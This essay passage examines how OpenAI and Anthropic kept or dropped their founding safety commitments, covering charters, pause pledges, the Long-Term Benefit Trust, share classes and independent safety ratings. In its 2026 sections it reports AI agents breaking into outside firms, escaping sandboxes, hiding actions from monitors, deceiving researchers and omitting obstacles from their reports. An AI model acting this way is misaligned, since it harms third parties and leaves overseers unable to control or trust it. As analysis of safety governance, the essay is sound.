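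The attorneys general also had the company carry over its Charter. The company must publish the Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain considers this an important concession, but points out that the clause does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

OpenAI accepted its firmest safety commitments ten years after its founding, under pressure from public officials. The founders contributed indirectly by forming a charity, which gave the attorneys general the authority to bargain over what became of it.

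### Altman's account of why he changed

In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group that had explained the mission to staff and the public. Two months later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing these in its public policy agenda as the principles that guide its work.

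The stop-and-assist clause is not among them. The closest passage comes under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is milder because OpenAI would keep competing. The Charter remains on OpenAI's website, and the company has not explained which text prevails where they differ.

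Altman's general defence is that people in a fast-moving field have to change their minds. He now calls OpenAI's worry in 2019 about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "misplaced", though he credits it with leading to the company's habit of releasing systems in stages and learning from each. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, The New Yorker asked him why so many safety researchers had left, and he said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. He added that some people want a leader who never changes his views, in a field where "things change extremely quickly".

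Altman is right that GPT-2 turned out to be far less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, and a company should revise beliefs that prove wrong. But a mistaken forecast about one model does not explain why the non-profit should no longer govern AGI, or why profits above a cap should no longer go to the public. Those changes followed from what investors wanted. Altman's principle of adaptability would also excuse almost any future change, and The Decoder reads it as reserving the right to change course. Outsiders can check one promise in it, that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change.

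### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

OpenAI's conduct since July 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. That month its agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Around the same time, OpenAI suspended its staff's access to a model trained for very long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

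On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by feedback, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety work. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

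OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organisations, and soon afterwards to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full hacking abilities.

Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that OpenAI put at 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), but the company did not disclose this until 23 October. In the meantime it had cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out, which they did through previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has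 told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

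These acts are costly signals only to the extent that an insincere company in the same position would have acted differently. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its agents had just broken into another firm's computers. More break-ins would have brought lawsuits and regulators, so a company that cared only about money might well have paused too. The August and September pauses were also short and came after the harm. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI found the fault before any customer did and lost a release to a close competitor. The loss was still moderate, since OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before.

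OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back GPT-6.1 as part of "pacing" its work and said the company's new requirements slow releases.

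OpenAI's own test results for GPT-6.2 Astra are mixed. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" and, in some tests, better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because it reported poorly to users. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, but its reporting is worse than that of GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, and OpenAI disclosed this at release.

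## What did Anthropic promise at its founding, and what became of it?

Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's 2018 Charter while he was its vice president for research, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Less than three years later, he and six colleagues left to found Anthropic, where they tried to give their purpose more legal force than the Charter had. The legal structure they built is still in place, though they have changed it. Their best-known voluntary promise, to pause if their safeguards fell behind their models, lasted less than two and a half years.

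### Why seven people left OpenAI

Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with so powerful a technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. The two explanations are hard to separate, because distrust of a chief executive's judgement about a dangerous technology will probably lead to personal conflict, which in turn makes people judge his decisions more harshly.

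People at Anthropic have compared OpenAI to the tobacco industry. The comparison is poor if they mean that OpenAI hides the danger, because OpenAI, unlike the cigarette makers, warned of the risks in its Charter. It is fairer if they mean that OpenAI sells a product its own leaders consider dangerous, but then it also applies to Anthropic.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's answer to that problem is an argument it calls the "race to the top", which starts from the belief that other companies and countries will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that not building it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives people of its benefits, while building it too fast is "reckless" (quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Anthropic's middle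 way is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. Rivals have little reason to copy a company that is losing, so the plan works only if Anthropic stays at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has built.

Some evidence supports the argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's within a year of the first one. But governments were asking for such documents at the time, so Anthropic's example may have mattered less than it appears.

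The weakness of the argument is that it gives Anthropic a reason to abandon any precaution that threatens its position. Safety measures that require little sacrifice are easy to keep and easy for rivals to copy. But a more demanding measure, such as a long pause, could make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier, and with it the influence that was supposed to justify building the technology at all. The founders could sincerely believe the argument and still give up their most demanding promises one after another.

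### Early statements about the frontier

At first Anthropic suggested that it would limit what it released and published. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released Claude only after the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. It also said it generally did not publish work that would speed up progress in AI capabilities.

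In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed better results than OpenAI's GPT-4 on common tests. Critics on LessWrong accused it of breaking its word. Some people remembered the founders saying that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier, but the company had published no such pledge, and outsiders cannot check what was said in conversation. Anthropic may still have misled people. If staff joined or funders invested because they believed the company would stay behind the frontier, it benefited from that belief even without a written pledge.

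Anthropic no longer suggests this. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that, on the day of the company's stock market listing, Amodei praised the staff who had enabled it "to build the most capable AI systems".

### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would need tighter security and stricter limits on its use than an ordinary chatbot. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the matching safeguards, the company would pause training or withhold the model.

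This promise was easier to check than OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause because it linked specific abilities to specific safeguards. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its board could amend the policy.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

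Kaplan's reason follows from the race to the top, and it may be right. If less careful companies would take Anthropic's place, a lone pause could leave the world no safer. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and it could have included the condition about a lead then. It added the condition later, when its models were far more capable and a pause had become a real possibility.

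In the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, one critic calls the policy "the mast" that Anthropic "untied", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The post considers five forces that might make Anthropic delay its next training run. It dismisses four of them (the policy, Anthropic's customers, the partners who finance its computing power, and public shareholders) but not the fifth, an independent trust.

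The change was an open strategic compromise, like BP's "reset" in 2025. Anthropic announced it, gave reasons and replaced the old text. A charge of safety-washing would have to be based on what the company later said about its willingness to stop.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's legal commitments have lasted longer. Its certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough because that status does not make directors directly accountable to the public.

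The founders' solution was a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company and the power to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design. The trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. They would also receive advance notice of certain important decisions.

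OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, soon after Anthropic had announced the trust. Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there, and Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. That was true, but a board can dismiss a chief executive, and the trust would eventually choose most of Anthropic's board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

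Anthropic told investors that its Long-Term Benefit Trust would not cause upheaval, and told the public that the trust would protect the mission, which might someday require upheaval. These promises are hard to keep together, and outsiders could not tell which one the legal text supported. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company's secrecy about the trust's powers, and one commenter summed up the worry that the governance was "ineffective by design".

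On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston, who had been checking whether Anthropic would meet its September 2027 deadline for that majority, accepted the claim with reservations.

The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. In 2023 they included Paul Christiano, who is well known for his research on making AI systems behave as intended. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, now chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former head of the US central bank, has joined it. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, considers the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Trustees like these may be good at judging whether executives are honest and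 competent, but they will depend on others to tell them whether a model is safe.

### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever.

Early press reports were less precise about who would control the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compared the plan to Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes at Meta and described a trust that controls board membership. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, the founders instead hold one special share together, and the trust chooses only a majority of the directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the same voting powers in a revised version of the prospectus.

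| Class of share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the votes on general matters |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors not chosen by the trust |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
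| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | No votes, except where the law requires them |

Only Class A and Class N shares give their owners a financial interest in the company.

NPR reports that the board has seven seats. The trust fills four of them, and the founders effectively fill the other three because they can outvote all other shareholders. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides, so four of the seven founders can decide any general shareholder vote. On the board, the trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three if they vote together.

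NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can dismiss Amodei only through the directors. If the directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them with people who would.

The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees. Thezvi also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

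Before the listing, investors were the danger to the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Under the new rules, no outside investor can end it without the founders, or outvote them in a general shareholder vote. An activist fund could not force a change of course through such a vote, even with a far larger stake than Elliott's in BP.

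This protects the mission from shareholders but makes the trust dependent on the people it may need to restrain. One important safeguard is that a single founder can save the trust by refusing to dissolve it. Michael Hiltzik writes in his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* that one of the "murkier aspects" of the arrangement is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

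The founders' control ends about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. After that, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust will then face much less opposition, but by Anthropic's own forecasts the most dangerous decisions may come long before that.

Shareholders without a majority can still sell their shares, and a falling share price affects the people who make the decisions. After the listing, each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees together held about $232 billion in shares. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge limits how much they personally gain from a reckless release, but founders who care about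 those charities still have a reason to want the share price to rise.

### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies did not develop it responsibly. It said it could not be sure that its safeguards would work or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict. It also told investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, and added, "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

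Unlike the tobacco companies in 1954, Anthropic told the people buying its shares that its products might be catastrophic, so it can hardly be accused of hiding the danger. But these warnings are weak evidence of sincerity. American companies list many risks in their prospectuses because shareholders can sue over any they omit, and the warning that Anthropic might fail to fulfill its purpose will also help it if someone later complains that it did.

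Thezvi thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger. He notes that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and wanted to sound "as much as possible like a normal company". He also points to its central business plan, "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Many safety researchers fear this process, known as recursive self-improvement, more than any other, because people could lose control of systems that improve faster than anyone can check them.

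### Costly decisions and lapses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that it will keep to a principle even when doing so hurts the company. It refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down in February 2026, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security". An insincere company would probably have signed. On 27 August a federal trial court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to a chronology in *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) from the investor site AllMind. A higher court could reverse the ruling.

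The refusal covered two uses of AI, and Anthropic works with the military in other ways. In November 2024 it made Claude available to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, whose software the military uses for targeting. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked NPR, "What part of that is AI for humanity?" Anthropic's stated purpose does not rule out defence work, so the contract breaks no specific promise, but it is far from what many people would understand by "AI for humanity".

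Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause in the same month that it accepted the government's penalty for refusing two military uses. One explanation is that the refusal lost it money and political favour but did not stop it from training better models, as a pause would have. If so, Anthropic is more willing to give up revenue for its principles than to give up its place at the frontier.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos fits the same pattern. In April 2026 it limited access to the model after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In June it released a related model, Fable 5, with added safeguards, to everyone, but kept Mythos for selected partners. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that the trust and the founders had agreed on the delay, but "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack"; it is still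 unknown what they would do if they were behind.

Anthropic's own tests also did harm in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed these three incidents itself, which counts in its favour, but the evaluations dated back to April. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

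*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that Anthropic had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. About two weeks earlier, the company had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant only that it did not need to stop all training, but it had still found some training too risky to continue despite its confidence in those safeguards.

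Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" less than two weeks later, after a researcher had resigned in protest. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, which is a small success for the race to the top. As for the other two proposals, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

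At the listing, in front of investors and cameras, Amodei made a stronger promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. In February the company had said that it would not pause without a significant lead. Both statements can be true only if Anthropic can always take the time it needs without falling behind.

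Amodei told CNBC that pacing was like driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how fast Anthropic could have moved, but they have some idea of how fast it did. In November METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI in their own work. The finding embarrassed Anthropic in the month of its listing, but it was also the kind of check that Amodei had asked for.

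### The break with the safety community

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of researchers and policy specialists who worry about dangerous AI. Many also belonged to the effective altruism movement, which came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Both groups were among the company's closest allies for most of its history.

Some of the best known among them turned against Anthropic before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

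Adler's claim about other researchers is second-hand, and Nolan's article does not show how many of them share his view. The criticism is still more damaging to Anthropic than an ordinary campaigner's would be, because it comes from people who agree with the company about the danger.

Anthropic answered that it had set out to create a race to the top and remained "true to our vision" of building AI with safety and humans at the centre. This answers the charge of betrayal, since the founders did intend to build advanced AI and said so. But it doesn't address the protesters' complaint, because they object to the plan that Anthropic describes openly in its prospectus and would do so even if the company had kept every promise.

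## Do labs founded on safety behave differently from other AI developers?

If a founding mission shapes conduct, OpenAI and Anthropic should act differently from developers such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Three independent ratings rank the two labs above every other company they cover, though the margin ranges from negligible to large depending on what the raters counted. These ratings rely mostly on what companies publish, and the evidence about what companies do is less favorable to the two labs.

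### Three ratings side by side

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and public trust, and nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met.

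A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published plan for controlling catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gave seven experts evidence on each company's research, testing, governance, lobbying and record of harm. The experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

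| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
| Evidence | To 31 December 2024 | Frameworks of 2025 | To 3 June 2026 |
| Method | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators | 12 companies, 65 weighted criteria | 9 companies, 37 indicators, expert grades |
| Scale | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) |
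| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Not rated | 16% | 0.65 |
| Others | IBM 53%; Nvidia, Salesforce 50%; Cohere 43%; Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI 37%; Apple 13% | G42 24%; Nvidia 16%; Magic 11%; Naver 10%; Cohere 8% | Z.ai 0.88; Alibaba Cloud 0.87; DeepSeek 0.47; Mistral 0.33 |

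The framework scores are all low. A company that copied the best provision anyone had written for each criterion would still score only 54%. The scores are also out of date, since Stelling and colleagues rated the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge to pause. SaferAI later updated its ratings, in July 2026.

### How large the gap is

The two labs founded on safety, OpenAI and Anthropic, are barely ahead on the White House commitments. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Two people scored the companies independently and at first disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, so a difference of one indicator means very little. The other companies differ far more from one another, with scores ranging from Google's 23 to Apple's 4.

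The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for developers of the most advanced AI. Its members averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. This gap is much larger than the one between Google and the two labs with a founding safety mission, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The framework ratings do put Anthropic and OpenAI clearly ahead of the other companies. The two are one point apart, and the next company, G42 of Abu Dhabi, is nine points behind them even though SaferAI helped write its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all score between 16% and 21%.

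Most of the labs' lead comes from what they wrote about safeguards and who is responsible for decisions. Anthropic, for example, scored 49% for governance, partly because it describes an executive whose job is to oversee the policy. Most of the twelve companies scored zero on that point. But on risk analysis, which covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurements would make it act, Anthropic scored 21%, the same as xAI and less than Meta's 27%.

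In the AI Safety Index, OpenAI is closer to Google DeepMind than to Anthropic. OpenAI and DeepMind received the same grade in three of the six areas, and OpenAI was one grade step higher in the other three. The big drop in scores comes below DeepMind, with Meta 0.69 points behind it.

Of the three sets of ratings, only the framework ratings show a gap between mission-founded labs and other developers that is clearly larger than the differences within each group. They are also the only ratings based solely on one policy document per company.

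### What the scores reward

A company that produces good documents can do well in all three ratings. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also earned full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and audio if none of their models produced either.

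In that study, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested their models for every type of risk named in the commitments, and only they had agreements giving a government institute access to their models. But neither earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team, which deals with abuse of its products. Google and Inflection earned it by making safety assessments part of their pre-launch process. A missing point may mean only that a company had published nothing on the subject, but a lab founded on safety has strong reason to publish evidence that its safety staff have power.

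Stelling and colleagues assumed that companies would follow their own frameworks, but warned that they may not. xAI had promised in its framework to share its safety test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

The Future of Life Institute looks at more of companies' conduct, including lawsuits and how models behave on tests, but still gives written policy a lot of weight. It scored the quality of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy at 5.7 out of 10, Google's at 5.6, OpenAI's at 5.4 and Meta's at 4.7. Meta's policy scored not far below the others, but the panel marked the company down because it was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey, which xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not do.

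The comparison is partly circular because one of the index's indicators covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety above profit. A lab can therefore earn credit for how its founders set it up, regardless of what it has done since.

Anthropic's grades show how little a broken promise can affect a company's results in the index. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the company a C+ for its safety framework and 2.67 overall. Anthropic then dropped its pledge to pause. In the next edition, in July 2026, its framework grade rose to a B− and its overall score fell by 0.01. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The other reviewers presumably gave more weight to the detail of the new policy and its provisions for outside review. The panel had also gained a member, so the small rise in the framework grade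 may not mean much, but it is hard to see any penalty for dropping the pledge.

### What the companies did

The labs' promises to halt development were less unusual than their founding stories suggest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting development. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, they include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

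Labs founded on safety and other developers have also retreated from their commitments in similar ways. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had also banned military uses of their models, and they reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

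Anthropic kept more of its military restrictions than the others, as its dispute with the Pentagon showed. The panel still criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. When interviewers pressed Dario Amodei about such a strike, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the red lines permit more than many people would expect.

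OpenAI and Anthropic both have founding missions, but they have lobbied differently on regulation. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, while OpenAI opposed it. Having a founding mission therefore cannot explain the difference. The panel considered Anthropic's approach to regulation generally positive and described both OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile. It also criticised OpenAI for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund.

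### Google DeepMind as an intermediate case

DeepMind began in London in 2010, five years before OpenAI, and its founders were already worried about the dangers of advanced AI. They sold it to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google set up an ethics board. They later sought a legal structure that would have made DeepMind more independent, and Google refused. In 2025 Google withdrew its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

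DeepMind's founders shared some of the fears of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but the company ended up without legal protection for its purpose. The Future of Life Institute lists it as a for-profit company that is part of Google. If the founders' concerns were enough to shape conduct, DeepMind should still behave like the other two labs. If those concerns need legal backing to last, it should behave more like Meta.

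DeepMind's ratings are mixed. In the AI Safety Index, it is just behind OpenAI and well ahead of Meta. In the framework ratings, it scores 20% to Meta's 21%, and its 12% for governance is the third-lowest of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating covers. The index counts safety research and reports on individual models, whereas they rated only the framework, in which DeepMind often uses noncommittal phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

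One interpretation is that the founders' concerns have lasted in the work DeepMind's researchers do themselves and have faded in the decisions Google makes. The panel could not tell which body inside the company, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. It also called the company "largely uncooperative on policy" and noticed a gap between what Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, says in public and how Google acts politically. Hassabis may still be entirely sincere, because he does not control Google's lobbying.

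OpenAI and DeepMind score close together on the index, although OpenAI has a non-profit committee that can halt a release and DeepMind has no equivalent. This suggests that legal structure is not decisive. However, the committee's power may matter only in an emergency, so a rating of ordinary practice would not reflect it.

### Late adoption at Meta and xAI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Meta, xAI and other developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Meta and xAI later did so, but six signatories, including Mistral, had published nothing when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Law has since added pressure. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies published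 and expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

Meta and xAI adopted their frameworks late but scored highest of all twelve companies on risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to a disaster. Meta, for instance, describes an AI system that automates an entire attack on a well-protected corporate network, and lists the abilities a model would need to carry it out. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks contain nothing as concrete.

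Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The panel noted that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, but Meta still received a D− for current harms, partly because of its record on children's safety. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate sexual images of minors on a large scale.

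xAI's framework also became less specific before it took effect. A draft contained thresholds for dangerous abilities, and xAI removed them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

xAI, however, made a legal commitment soon after it began, so calling it a late adopter is not quite fair. Elon Musk, OpenAI's former co-chair, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. A month later it became a benefit corporation whose purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It quietly gave up that status in May 2024 but was still claiming it in May 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026.

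The comparison therefore depends heavily on how a single company is classified. If xAI counts as mission-founded, the average index score of the mission-founded labs drops from 2.47 to 1.86, below DeepMind's score. If DeepMind counts and xAI does not, mission-founded labs take the top three places by a wide margin.

### Other explanations for the gap

OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the other companies in much more than their founding. They are younger and smaller than Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and AI is their whole business. A single policy can cover nearly everything they sell, whereas Amazon's AI models are a small part of a company that also runs warehouses. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the White House commitments made little sense for certain signatories. For example, companies that mostly do not build models signed a commitment to protect them.

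Anthropic's better grade for current harms may also partly reflect who its customers are. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they say chatbots encouraged, and a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case over children's safety. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has fewer lonely teenagers among its users.

The choice of indicators also favours some kinds of company. Mistral, which came last in the index, publishes models that anyone can download and modify. It told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit that approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Chinese developers operate under binding rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content and have less reason to publish voluntary promises, so an index that rewards such promises may underrate these developers.

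Only two labs were clearly founded on safety, and the founders of one had worked at the other. If both write detailed policies, the cause could be their missions or the habits of a few dozen people who once worked together.

The ratings support the modest conclusion that by 2025 the labs founded on safety had written firmer and more detailed safety plans than other developers.

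## Do people trust early responsibility more than late responsibility?

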